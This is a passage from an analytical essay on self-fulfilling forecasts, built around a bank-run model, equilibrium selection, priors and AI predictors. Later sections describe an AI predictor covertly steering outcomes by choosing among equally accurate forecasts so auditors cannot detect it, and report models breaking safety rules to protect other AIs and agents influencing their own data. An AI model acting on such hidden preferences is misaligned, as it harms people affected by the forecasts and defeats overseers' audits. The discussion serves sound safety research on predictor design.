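Bergin and Lipman objected in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996) that these results depend on errors being equally likely in every state of the population. They proved that if error rates can vary between states, some choice of rates will select any equilibrium that is stable under the learning process without errors. Suppose the hunters make errors with probability ε when most of them hunt hares, but are more careful when most hunt the stag, with an error probability of ε^4. Leaving the stag still takes 25 errors, but their combined probability is now on the order of ε^100, compared with ε^75 for leaving hares. The population then spends almost all its time hunting the stag. Anyone who uses stochastic stability to select an equilibrium therefore has to explain where the errors come from.

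The form of the errors matters as well as their frequency. Suppose the newspaper's only errors are rare misprints, each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and that it retrains fully between them. A misprint moves the forecast from the low basin to the high one with probability 0.4 and in the other direction with probability 0.6. The forecast then spends 60% of the time near 0.1 and 40% near 0.9, however rare the misprints are. Both forecasts are stochastically stable, and the height of the barriers doesn't matter because a single misprint can cross them.

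A more realistic source of noise is the outcomes themselves. The newspaper doesn't observe f(p), only whether there was a run. If it updates after each week by the gradient rule, its step is α g′(p)(Y − p), where Y is 1 after a run and 0 otherwise. The average step is the stop-gradient update, and the variance around it is

α² g′(p)² f(p)(1 − f(p))

The factor f(p)(1 − f(p)) comes from sampling. It is 0.09 at the outer fixed points and 0.24 at 0.6, so the noise is greatest where the outcome is least certain. The other factor comes from the scoring rule, which produces larger steps where G curves more sharply. The pull towards the fixed point grows in proportion to this curvature, while the variance grows with its square. To find the barriers for this noise, one therefore divides the gap at each point by g′(p) f(p)(1 − f(p)) and integrates the result.

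For the quadratic score, the barrier around 0.1 is then about 3.6 times as high as the one around 0.9, and for the logarithmic score about 4.1 times. Sampling error alone thus doesn't change the selection. But a designer can change it by choosing a rule that curves much more at low forecasts, such as

G(p) = e^(5(1 − p))/5

This is the reversed exponential rule with K = 5, and its curvature is about 55 times as large at 0.1 as at 0.9. A newspaper trained with it takes much larger and noisier steps when its forecasts are low than when they are high. The barrier around 0.9 is now about 2.7 times as high as the one around 0.1, so the newspaper spends most of its time forecasting a run if the learning rate is low enough. The basins are the same as under any other rule. Stop-gradient training removes the predictor's incentive to prefer one fixed point, but the scoring rule can still make one more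 likely through its effect on the noise.

### How long the long run lasts

With the constant noise of the earlier calculation, and a newspaper that closes a tenth of the gap each week, the average waiting times are as follows:

| Standard deviation of the weekly error | From 0.9 to 0.1 | From 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 percentage points | about 150 years | about 3 million years |
| 3.2 percentage points | about 11 years | about 110 years |

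With the smaller errors, a newspaper that starts at 0.9 will keep forecasting runs for longer than most newspapers exist. The larger errors bring the waiting times closer to a human timescale, but they also weaken the selection, and the newspaper then spends about 9% of its time above 0.6.

Sampling error leads to a similar conflict. Suppose the newspaper uses the quadratic score and moves its forecast 5% of the way towards each week's outcome, so that a run raises a forecast of 0.9 to 0.905 and a quiet week lowers it to 0.855. The forecast then takes about 40 years on average to get from 0.9 to 0.1. If the newspaper moves it only 1% of the way, the forecasts are much steadier, but the same change takes about 15,000 years. Depositors' habits, deposit insurance and the bank itself would change long before that, and f would change with them.

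Ellison described the same problem in game theory in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993). When everyone in a large population responds to everyone else, enough simultaneous errors can take so long to occur that the starting point matters far more than stochastic stability. He found that change comes much faster when people respond only to their neighbours, because a small cluster of errors can then spread. This mechanism doesn't apply to a single newspaper, which has no neighbours from which a new forecast could spread.

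An AI system that practises in a simulation could go through millions of rounds in a short time, so the long-run result might describe it. But the simulation would have to include the public's reaction, and the selected forecast would depend on how well the developers had modelled that reaction. Developers also usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, which shrinks both the steps and the noise. Under the usual schedules, the errors soon become too small to carry the forecast over a barrier, and it stays in the basin it has reached.

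## Priors and starting points

Most of the learning processes above end on the side of 0.6 where they began, so the starting forecast largely determines the result. That forecast usually comes from a prior, which ordinarily means what a predictor believes before it sees the evidence. But people use the word for several different things, and these differ in what they can decide.

A prior can be a belief about the event before anyone announces a forecast. For example, the newspaper may think a run has a 30% chance this week if it prints nothing. This belief alone does not rank the fixed points, because each would come true if announced, whatever the chance would have been without a forecast. The newspaper still needs a rule for getting from the 30% to a forecast.

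A prior can also be a belief about which forecast the newspaper will issue. In a post about oracles (AI systems that only answer questions), Rubi and Johannes consider a predictor that replaces every reference to its own forecast with such a belief. This stops the regress in which the forecast depends on a model of the readers, whose behavior depends on the forecast. The predictor gets a single answer, which may be wrong. If its belief is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average of f is about 0.489, and announcing that figure makes the chance of a run 0.462. If the predictor is instead certain that it will announce 0.9, it calculates a chance of 0.9 and announces it. The same is true of 0.1 and 0.6, so a predictor that is certain it will announce a particular fixed point will do so. Rubi and Johannes leave open which prior such a predictor should use.

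In machine learning, a prior is often a system's tendency to learn some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well, also called its inductive bias. This tendency comes from the system's design and training method, and it can exist without anyone choosing it or writing it down.

### The tracing procedure

In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, the tracing procedure leads from a prior to an equilibrium. The players start with a common prior, which gives a probability for each choice that each player might make. Every player plans a best response to it. These plans usually don't match the prior, so the players have to revise their expectations, which changes their plans again.

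van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, sets out how the procedure brings the two together. It replaces the game with a series of games in which each player's payoff is

(1 − t) × (payoff against the prior) + t × (payoff against the others' actual plans)

Here t is a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1, and is unrelated to the belief threshold in an earlier section. Only the prior counts at t = 0, and by t = 1 it has dropped out, leaving the players in the original game. The procedure follows a continuous path of equilibria between these two points. Van Damme suggests reading t as the players' degree of confidence in the solution they have reached so far.

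Suppose that in the stag hunt the prior gives the first hunter a 50% chance of hunting the stag and the second hunter a 90% chance. Each needs to be 75% sure that the other will hunt the stag before doing the same, so at t = 0 the first hunter plans to hunt the stag and the second plans to hunt hares. As t rises, each hunter gives more weight to the other's current plan and less to the prior. The first hunter's estimate that the second will hunt the stag falls to 0.9(1 − t), which reaches 75% at t = 1/6. The second hunter's estimate that the first will hunt the stag rises, but it would not reach 75% until t = 1/2. The first hunter therefore switches to hares before the second can switch to the stag, and both then stay with hares until t = 1.

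If the prior gave the first hunter a 72% chance of hunting the stag instead of 50%, the second hunter would switch first and both would end up hunting the stag. At exactly 70%, both hunters reach their thresholds at the same time, and the path branches towards all three equilibria. Harsanyi showed that such failures to select a single equilibrium are exceptional and added a logarithmic variant of the procedure to cover them. He also acknowledged that the result depends heavily on the prior.

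Harsanyi and Selten therefore needed a way to construct a prior. When they compare two equilibria, they suppose that each player expects the others to follow one of the two, and they treat every degree of confidence from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A hunter goes after the stag if he is more than 3/4 confident that the other hunter will, so the prior gives each hunter a 25% chance of hunting the stag. Hunting hares is the best response to this prior and remains so at every t, which agrees with risk dominance.

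Carlsson and van Damme call selection from an assumed uniform prior somewhat ad hoc. The assumption matters more when there are more players. Suppose three hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 0.35, and one who chooses the stag gets 1 if the other two also choose it and 0 otherwise. By formulas van Damme gives, Harsanyi and Selten's prior leads all three to hunt the stag, while a global game, in which players are slightly unsure of the payoffs, leads them to hunt hares.

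Other starting points give different results. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) studies a version that starts from a game in which each player gets 1 for choosing the first action on their list and 0 for any other. In the stag hunt, this version selects stag or hares, whichever comes first on both lists.

The players' payoffs also affect where the path goes. In *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, Dong and Zhang (2026) study games that pay only if everyone chooses the same action, and they always start with every action equally likely. They prove that with two players, their version leads to the action with the largest sum of the square roots of the players' payoffs. If action A pays the players 16 and 1 and action B pays them 5 and 4, the sums are 5 and about 4.2, so the path leads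 to A. Risk dominance would select B, because 5 × 4 is more than 16 × 1.

### Tracing with one predictor

The following version for a lone predictor is a new adaptation and not part of Harsanyi and Selten's theory. The newspaper has no other player's plan to guess, but it does face a quantity that reacts to its announcement, namely the chance of a run. Let c be the prior forecast. At stage t, the newspaper treats the chance of a run as (1 − t)c + t f(p) and holds that figure fixed while it chooses what to announce. Under any strictly proper score, the best announcement is the figure itself, so

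p = (1 − t)c + t f(p)

At t = 0 this gives p = c, and at t = 1 it gives p = f(p), so p is a fixed point. The equation has the same form as the earlier one for a newspaper whose readers might ignore its forecast. There, λ was the probability that readers would follow it, whereas t is only a stage in a calculation.

The bank-run function gives these paths:

| t | p when c = 0.5 | p when c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
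| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| 0.8 | 0.285 | 0.787 |
| 0.9 | 0.178 | 0.841 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 |

A prior of 0.5 leads to the low forecast and a prior of 0.7 to the high one. When c = 0.5 and t is above about 0.92, the equation also has two solutions above 0.6, which end at 0.6 and 0.9 at t = 1. No continuous path connects them to the prior, so the procedure does not reach them.

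A path cannot cross 0.6, because f(0.6) = 0.6 and the equation can therefore hold at p = 0.6 before t reaches 1 only if c = 0.6. So every prior below 0.6 leads to 0.1 and every prior above it to 0.9, the same split as the basins of attraction under retraining. If c is exactly 0.6, the forecast can stay there throughout, but at t ≈ 0.82 the path splits and also leads to 0.1 and 0.9, much as it did for the hunters with the 70% prior.

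Although the results agree, tracing has an advantage over retraining. A newspaper that retrains publishes inaccurate forecasts along the way, while one that traces finishes the calculation first and publishes only the result, though it has to know f to do so. Tracing also works for the self-defeating traffic forecast, where full retraining does not.

The procedure needs no payoffs beyond a strictly proper score, and any such score gives the same result. In this respect it suits a lone predictor better than risk dominance or payoff dominance, but its result depends entirely on c.

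The selected forecast also depends on the decision to trace. A newspaper could instead announce the fixed point nearest to its prior, which would be 0.6 for a prior of either 0.5 or 0.7. Both rules are easy to state and lead to an accurate forecast, so someone who defends a particular prior must also defend the rule applied to it.

### Ways to choose the prior forecast

A newspaper with no information might treat all outcomes as equally likely. With two outcomes, a run and no run, c is 0.5 and tracing leads to 0.1. If an editor instead lists three outcomes: no run, a run at the branches, and a run through the bank's app, then the chance of a run is 2/3 and tracing leads to 0.9, even though the bank and its depositors are the same.

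Game theory has a similar difficulty. Van Damme shows that listing one of a player's strategies twice can change Harsanyi and Selten's solution, because their theory assumes that players are equally likely to choose any listed strategy by mistake. A machine learning developer can cause a similar effect unintentionally, because a newly initialised classifier typically gives each class about the same probability. Splitting the class for runs in two may therefore move the first forecast across 0.6.

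A more informative choice for c is the chance of a run if nobody announces anything. This is a fact about the bank, and the newspaper could estimate it from weeks when it printed no forecast. It adds information to f, because two banks with the same response function may have different baseline chances of a run. Heitzig's set-valued answers, described in a later section, also involve a no-information baseline.

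However, it can be hard to observe a week without a forecast, because readers who are used to a weekly figure may take a missing one as bad news. Rubi and Johannes discuss a training method in which the developer hides a small random share of forecasts until the outcomes are known, and trains the predictor only on those cases. They point out that this is slow and expensive, and that people who want an answer will probably rephrase the question and ask again. The predictor's other answers then influence the outcome even though the original one stayed hidden.

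When there is a second predictor, asking each one what would happen without its own forecast no longer gives a single answer. Suppose two newspapers each forecast what would happen if they printed nothing, knowing that depositors will still read the other paper. If depositors react to either paper as f describes, the first paper's forecast must be f of the second's, and the second's must be f of the first's. Rubi and Johannes observe that only fixed points can then be in equilibrium. Both papers may forecast 0.1, or both may forecast 0.9.

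### Data from a world already at a fixed point

If c is estimated from past data, as the share of weeks with a run, it depends on what the newspaper was announcing at the time. If the newspaper always announced 0.9, about 90% of the weeks had runs, so c is about 0.9 and tracing leads back to 0.9. When c equals a fixed point exactly, p = c solves the equation at every t, so the procedure leaves c unchanged.

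A little data is enough to produce this effect. After ten weeks of announcing 0.9, the chance that fewer than six had runs is about 0.2%, so the newspaper will almost certainly stay on the high side. After a history of announcing 0.6, small sampling errors determine which side of 0.6 c falls on. If the newspaper announced 0.1 in some weeks and 0.9 in the others, it ends up on the low side when more than three-eighths of the weeks were at 0.1.

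Inductive bias can strengthen the effect. Suppose that the newspaper's AI has to learn f from records in which the announcements were all close to 0.1, and that it prefers straight lines. Near 0.1 the curve has a slope of 0.4, so the AI learns roughly

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.4(p − 0.1)

This line meets the diagonal only at 0.1. Under the learned function, announcing 0.9 would make the chance of a run 42%, but the true chance would be 90%. An AI with the same preference for straight lines, but with records from around 0.9, would find only the fixed point at 0.9. Neither AI would have to choose between forecasts, because each would have learned a function with only one fixed point. Here the training data and the inductive bias together select the forecast.

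So far f has stayed the same while the predictor learned, but the public may change too. Imagine a man who often asks an AI system what he will do next and tends to do whatever it predicts, if he can see how. The first predictions make his behaviour slightly more regular. The system learns from this and predicts more of the same, especially the parts that work well as suggestions, and he becomes more regular still. Together they arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast, although the system was not searching for one. If the system can foresee this process, even in part, it may predict the later pattern straight away, and much of the convergence then happens in its own calculations.

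Depositors could also develop habits. After years of high forecasts, they might keep less money in the bank and withdraw sooner, which would raise f for every announcement. The low fixed point might then no longer exist, which would be another reason for the data to favour 0.9.

### Simplicity and salience

When several explanations fit the data, researchers often prefer the simplest. The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are about equally simple as numbers, so this preference has to apply to how a predictor chooses its forecasts. Rubi and Johannes argue that training may favour a predictor that reports its estimated probabilities over one that maximizes its expected score. Both predictors have to estimate the probabilities, but the second also has to work out which report would score best. On historical data, where forecasts had no influence, this extra calculation doesn't improve the expected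 score if the scoring rule is proper.

If they are right, simplicity favours accurate forecasts over exaggerated ones, but it doesn't determine which accurate forecast a predictor gives. Rubi and Johannes give the example of an event for which forecasts of 80% and 30% would each be accurate if made. A score maximizer would choose 80%, but a truthful predictor would need some other way to choose. They think a predictor might report the first fixed point it finds. For the bank run, a search upwards from zero would find 0.1 first, and a search downwards from one would find 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise say that under methods that ignore the forecast's influence, the choice depends on contingent facts such as initialization. They regard this as a possible safety advantage, since the predictor is then not choosing the fixed point to serve a goal.

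People sometimes solve coordination problems by choosing whatever option stands out, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Carlsson and van Damme note that many game theorists would consider the better equilibrium of a stag hunt to be one. Prominence helps because each person expects the others to notice the same option. This applies to depositors, and a published forecast may itself be what stands out to them, but f already includes their reaction. The newspaper has nobody to match, so it gains nothing by choosing a prominent number. It might still favour one out of habit. For example, an AI trained on human forecasts may have learned to prefer round numbers, which could affect where its search begins.

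### Whether a prior only postpones the choice

One could object that this approach replaces the choice of a forecast with the choice of a prior. In the bank-run case, choosing any c below 0.6 amounts to choosing a forecast of 0.1, and an editor who wanted to announce 0.9 could propose a prior of 0.7. The objection is sound when someone picks c for a particular bank and already knows f, since calling c a prior then does nothing to justify the forecast.

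This objection has less force if the newspaper fixes the method in advance. Suppose it decides, before any bank is in trouble, that c will always be the frequency of runs in weeks without a forecast. The editors then cannot adjust the prior to get the result they want for one bank, and outsiders can check the figure and argue about it before it affects anyone's savings. One decision about the method covers every later forecast, and the estimate of c only has to be on the correct side of 0.6.

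Near the boundary of 0.6, though, the estimate may be too imprecise. If 58 of 100 weeks without a forecast had runs, the sampling error is about five percentage points, so the records cannot show whether the true frequency is above or below 0.6. The published forecast will still be either 0.1 or 0.9. Basing the prior on facts also doesn't make the forecast neutral. Publishing it would lower the chance of a run from 55% to 10% at one bank and raise it from 65% to 90% at another.

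The reply also works only for a prior that someone has stated. A trained system's inductive bias is spread across its parameters, so the developer cannot read off a value of c. The developer can instead test the system on simulated publics with known response functions and record which fixed point it announces in each case. But the system might select fixed points differently when it forecasts for a real public.

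## Preferences among equally accurate forecasts

A belief can be self-fulfilling even if nobody announces it. In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a man called Bob who is about to leap across a chasm. Confidence helps him, and his chance of success equals his degree of confidence that he will succeed. If he is 30% confident, he has a 30% chance, and if he is certain, he will reach the other side.

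Bob's response function is therefore f(p) = p, the same function Oesterheld and colleagues started from in their proof that exaggeration can benefit a predictor. Every degree of confidence from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, so Bob has infinitely many accurate beliefs to choose from, whereas the newspaper has three accurate forecasts.

### Accuracy as a payoff

Epistemic decision theory treats adopting a belief as a choice and the belief's accuracy as the payoff. Normally the best choice is the probability that the evidence supports. In Bob's case, the best choice depends on how he calculates expected accuracy.

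In the evidential version, Bob asks how likely success is, given that his confidence in it is p. The answer is p, so his expected score is the honest score G(p). Under the quadratic rule, G(p) is highest when p is 0 or 1, so Bob should be certain of either failure or success, and the two score equally well.

In the causal version, Bob counts only the effects of his confidence. His chance of success is one of those effects, so he gets the same answer. The two versions differ when his confidence doesn't affect his chance of success but still indicates it. Suppose that strong legs give Bob both his confidence and his chance of success, so that the two are always equal although neither affects the other. An evidential reasoner still favours certainty. A causal reasoner takes the state of his legs as given, so if he thinks he has a 70% chance, he can do no better than be 70% confident, and the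 same holds for any other figure. Each degree of confidence is then stable in the same sense as a stable forecast, and the causal calculation doesn't rank them.

Greaves found that a variant of the causal theory fits most of her cases, but that no version handles all of them. In the hardest case, Emily can see a child in front of her, and ten more children may come out of a summerhouse to play. They can read her mind, and each comes out with probability 1 − c/2, where c is her confidence that the first child is there. If Emily believes her eyes, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out, and her expected squared errors add up to 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that the visible child is absent, she can be certain that all ten will come out, and her total error is 1, from being wrong about the visible child.

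Few people would call that second set of beliefs rational. Greaves took the case as support for the view that believing rationally is different from pursuing accuracy by any available means. A newspaper that announces that a run is certain, in order to make the week more predictable, makes much the same trade as Emily. Bob makes no such trade when he chooses between his two certainties, so if he chooses to be certain of success, it must be for some reason other than accuracy.

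### Whether the evidence permits several beliefs

Many philosophers accept Uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence makes at most one attitude towards a claim rational. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* (Tokhadze 2022) sets out an opposing view, extreme permissivism, which holds that some bodies of evidence permit a person either to believe a claim or to believe its negation. Roger White, who coined the term, argued against the view.

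Bob's leap offers an argument for it:

1. Before forming a view, Bob knows that he will succeed if he becomes certain of success and fail if he becomes certain of failure.
2. He therefore knows that whichever of these beliefs he forms will be true.
3. Evidence permits a person to form a belief that they know will be true once they have formed it.
4. Bob has the same evidence when he considers either belief.
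5. His evidence therefore permits both.

A defender of Uniqueness can reject the third premise by saying that epistemic rationality is about tracking facts that don't depend on one's own mind. On this view, Bob is settling whether he will succeed, and the rules for weighing evidence don't apply to that, just as they don't apply to choosing a holiday. But it is hard to say where those rules stop applying. Near the forecast of 0.1, a one-point change in the newspaper's announced forecast moves the chance of a run by 0.4 percentage points, so the newspaper is partly discovering that chance and partly changing it.

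Another reply rejects the fourth premise. Once Bob is certain of success, his evidence includes that certainty, which a pessimistic Bob would lack. The two Bobs then have different evidence, so Uniqueness allows them different beliefs. A permissivist can answer that the question was which belief to form, and that before forming it Bob had only one body of evidence.

Ross (2021) defends a version of Uniqueness that applies across people and to every kind of attitude, and argues that a slight modification can accommodate even the hardest alleged counterexamples. This version also allows for rational dilemmas, in which no attitude is rational. One could say that Bob faces such a dilemma, but he will still leap with some degree of confidence.

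It matters little who is right when choosing among 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, because the evidence doesn't settle the choice either if it permits all three forecasts or if the rules of evidence don't apply.

### Whether practical reasons may decide

Bob has an excellent practical reason to be certain of success, because he would then survive. David Velleman's 1989 account of "epistemic freedom" suggests that Bob may act on that reason. Velleman argued that people deciding what to do are free to believe any of several incompatible things about their next action, because whichever they believe will come true. A traveller who decides to take the train doesn't first need evidence that she will take it. On Velleman's account, her intention is a belief that makes itself true, and she can choose it because she wants to make the journey.

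Critics object that wanting to survive gives Bob a reason to want the belief, not a reason to think it true. They also point out that people generally cannot believe things at will. Even for a large prize, someone could not make themselves believe that the moon is made of cheese. Velleman's defenders can reply that the prize fails because the belief would stay false, whereas Bob's would become true if he held it. But even if the evidence permits either belief, Bob may be unable to choose between them.

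Bob also doesn't need a practical reason to choose. In the story of Buridan's ass, an ass starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. A sensible ass would pick one anyway. If Bob's two certainties are equally good as beliefs, perhaps he can do the same, without weighing what happens to him.

The limits of human will don't matter in the newspaper case, because announcing a forecast is an action. An AI that has worked out all three fixed points can print any of them. If it has a preference about what happens to the bank, neither the evidence nor the demand for accuracy prevents it from acting on that preference.

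### What a preference costs

Suppose one newspaper's AI prefers that the bank fail and another's prefers that it survive. Each week, the first announces a 90% chance of a run and the second announces a 10% chance. Runs follow about 90% of the first AI's forecasts and 10% of the second's, so a reader who compares forecasts with outcomes will find both AIs accurate.

Under the quadratic rule, the two AIs also get the same mix of scores. On average, each scores 0.98 in nine weeks out of ten and −0.62 in the other. One AI gets the low score when there is no run, and the other gets it when there is a run. An auditor who saw only the scores could not tell which AI wanted the bank to fail.

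For a predictor that limits itself to accurate forecasts, the price of a preference is the difference in G between the best-scoring fixed point and the preferred one:

| Preferred forecast | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score | Score with G(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the 0.30 loss in score might go unnoticed. A predictor that always announced 0.6 would be accurate and have an average score of 0.52. Someone who didn't know about the other fixed points would conclude that this bank was hard to predict. Because G is strictly convex, preferring the middle forecast always lowers the score without reducing accuracy.

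A designer could use a rule such as G(p) = p², so that a predictor would lose score by acting on a preference for the bank's survival. But that rule gives runs a higher score, so a predictor could still act on a preference for runs without losing any.

A predictor that is willing to exaggerate also gives up a different amount of score by choosing a low forecast. Its best forecast is that a run is certain, which scores about 0.048 points more than its best low forecast. It would choose the low forecast only if it valued a week without a run at more than about 0.056 points.

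A predictor that answers many questions has more ways to act on a preference. If it forecasts for twenty separate banks with the same response function, it can choose 0.1 or 0.9 for each. That gives about a million combinations, all equally accurate and with the same expected total score. The predictor could therefore protect the banks in one city and endanger those in another.

Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem using a trusted predictor of share prices. Whether it forecast a rise or a fall, its forecast would prompt the trades that made it true. Ideally the predictor would choose the forecast that was better for humanity, but then its developers would have to specify what is better. One reason they chose a system that only answers questions was to avoid having to specify this.

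### How bad an accurate forecast can be

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2019 that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. His example in *Predicting perverse donors* is a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and asks it to predict the amount. The donor then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction. A prediction of £1 million produces a gift of £999,999, and every other positive prediction is also £1 too high. The only accurate prediction is zero, which leaves the charity with nothing.

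The result would be the same if the donor subtracted a penny instead of a pound. If the donor could also fine the charity, the only accurate prediction would be the largest possible fine. A small quirk in how people respond to predictions can therefore move the only accurate prediction very far from what would have happened if no prediction had been made.

The predictor in this example can do harm without a preference among forecasts, because only one forecast is accurate. Armstrong's claim matters for preferences because it means that accuracy doesn't guarantee a forecast close to the ordinary course of events. If several forecasts are accurate, some may be far from it.

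Armstrong also considers predictions that open up "exotic corners" of strategy by leading people to do things they would not otherwise have considered. Whether a predictor would make them depends on how self-confirming they are compared with ordinary predictions, and on whether the predictor can explore well enough to find them. A system that keeps learning while people act on its forecasts could move gradually towards an exotic outcome, even if the past data it was trained on contained none.

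A newspaper that prints one number has only three accurate options, but an AI that writes a full report on the bank, including what depositors and regulators will do, may have many more, since each report could influence events differently.

### Evidence that predictors acquire preferences

The argument so far shows that a preference could decide between forecasts without loss of accuracy, but not that any predictor has such a preference. In an early experiment on a related question, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether learning systems exploit their influence on the data they will later receive (*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, 2020).

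One of their tests resembles a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own future self. In each round, defecting always gives the agent more immediate reward than cooperating but lowers the reward available in the next round. An agent trained to maximize only its current reward should always defect, so if it often cooperates, its training has somehow rewarded it for influencing the future.

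Some agents did learn to cooperate after the researchers added population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst-performing learners with copies of the best. Cooperating improved an agent's later conditions, so agents that cooperated did better over several rounds and were copied more often. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also failed the test in some runs. In a simulated recommendation service, strong versions of the population method improved their performance partly by changing the users.

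Krueger and colleagues also tested rotating the learners among several copies of the environment as a remedy. Each learner's influence then usually benefited a different learner, and the agents passed the tests.

These results fit Oesterheld and colleagues' warning that selecting predictors by their total score can reward influence. A newspaper that behaved the same way, however, would make the bank more predictable. The agents had no preference between outcomes that gave equal reward, so the experiment doesn't address the tie between 0.1 and 0.9.

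Language models provide more direct evidence of preferences about content. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that more capable models' choices fitted a single ranking more closely. *AI Safety* (2026) discusses peer preservation, in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. Because this behaviour often doesn't help with the user's task, the paper suggests that models may learn it by imitating human drives in their training texts.

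In these cases, the models were choosing between outcomes or carrying out tasks. Choosing among equally accurate forecasts is different, and a model that states a preference may not act on it when it forecasts. But developers often build forecasting systems from language models, and further training for accuracy would not necessarily remove an existing preference. Such training corrects tendencies that lower the score, and choosing 0.1 over 0.9 doesn't lower it when both are accurate.

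### Training that never rewards consequences

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that developers could train a predictor that is unlikely to acquire harmful preferences. LawZero, a research organisation that Bengio founded, is developing the predictor as part of a planned system called the Scientist AI. The predictor starts from random settings instead of an existing language model, and learns to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed set of data. The data record most written claims as things that somebody said, so that the predictor can explain people's goals without adopting them.

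The central requirement is that training be consequence-invariant, meaning that no part of it may reward or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. For example, developers may not choose between two versions by comparing their errors after release.

The predictor may still estimate the effects of its own forecasts, using a response function f(q) that gives the probability of a run if the system announced q. A separate program then searches for a q such that f(q) = q. If there are several, the program must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm.

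Under this division, a predictor that preferred a run could no longer favor one by announcing 0.9 and remain accurate on every question, because it doesn't make the announcement. If the program chose the lowest fixed point, the predictor would have to misstate f so that no low fixed point appeared. Below 0.6, the curve falls as much as 5.4 percentage points below the diagonal, so the predictor would have to overstate the chance of a run by more than that for at least one announcement.

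The error might be hard to catch, though. If the program always announces 0.9, nobody observes what would have followed 0.1. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account of the same design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that ensuring accurate answers to such hypothetical questions remains an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data.

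### The bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues also give a theorem about the errors that remain after imperfect training. They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss, and call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. This is so even though a guardrail, a check on each answer before release, withholds answers that seem too risky. At every stage of training,

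probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a million were dangerous in any band and training multiplied the share by at most 100, the probability would be no higher than one in 10,000.

The argument that R is small applies to harms that need many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 replies to each. If one in a hundred predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000). This figure is only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The argument that C is small rests on consequence-invariance, since training that ignores consequences does not directly favour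 the rare predictors that coordinate their errors.

Assuming C is finite, the theorem takes only a short calculation to prove, and most of the work is showing that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band could refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it. They also assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer events, and that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the predictor were perfect.

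This argument applies poorly to a bank run, because the predictor could cause one by misstating f for a single bank, without coordinating thousands of answers. The theorem is more relevant to a predictor that tried to steer twenty banks, or the whole financial system, over several years.

The guardrail could still stop some bad forecasts for a single bank. It compares the log-odds of the harm, log(p/(1 − p)), with and without the forecast. If the chance of a run would be 30% without an announcement, announcing 0.9 raises the log-odds by about 3.0 and announcing 0.6 raises them by about 1.3, while announcing 0.1 lowers them. A limit of 1 would allow only the low forecast. But if a run were already 95% likely, all three forecasts would pass, and the choice would depend on the audited rule.

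### Indifference as symmetry

Judging whether a predictor has a preference requires a definition of having none. Fornasiere and colleagues call an agent goal-directed if it breaks a symmetry between outcomes by preferring one to another, all else being equal. Bengio and colleagues make this precise by requiring a consequence-invariant predictor to give the same answers under every rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged.

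Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The probability of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor forecasts for it, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, much as in Bob's case. A predictor that wanted the marker to stay near 3 would, at 0, forecast a step to the right with a probability above one half. But reflecting the line about 0 leaves the situation there unchanged, so an invariant predictor must give both directions equal probability at that point. The condition therefore rules out steering towards 3, but not towards 0, because the reflection doesn't move 0.

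The result also depends on treating all forecasts as equally likely beforehand. Bengio and colleagues note that if the prior put all its probability on one fixed point, a predictor that followed that prior would count as invariant. A predictor can therefore pass this test even if its prior is biased.

For the bank, the condition says little, because runs and quiet weeks differ in far more than their names, and exchanging them would not leave the rest of the world unchanged. One can still see what it would require by inventing a bank for which the exchange works:

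f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.9)

This function stays the same if we swap "run" and "no run." A predictor that treats the two alike and doesn't randomize must give them the same probability, so it has to announce 0.5. That forecast is accurate, but it scores 0.50 under the quadratic rule. A predictor that prefers either outcome can announce 0.1 or 0.9 instead and score 0.82, which is 0.32 higher.

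Fornasiere and colleagues similarly suggest choosing the consistent prediction that commits least about the future. In the original bank-run case, that would plausibly be 0.6, the forecast closest to even odds. The rule doesn't depend on whether runs are good or bad, but announcing 0.6 instead of 0.1 makes a run six times as likely.

### Signs of a preference

Bengio and colleagues present their symmetry condition as a specification rather than a practical test, because a tester would have to find a real symmetry between outcomes. But in a simulation, the tester can build one. The following design is a proposal based on the arguments above, and no one has reported running it.

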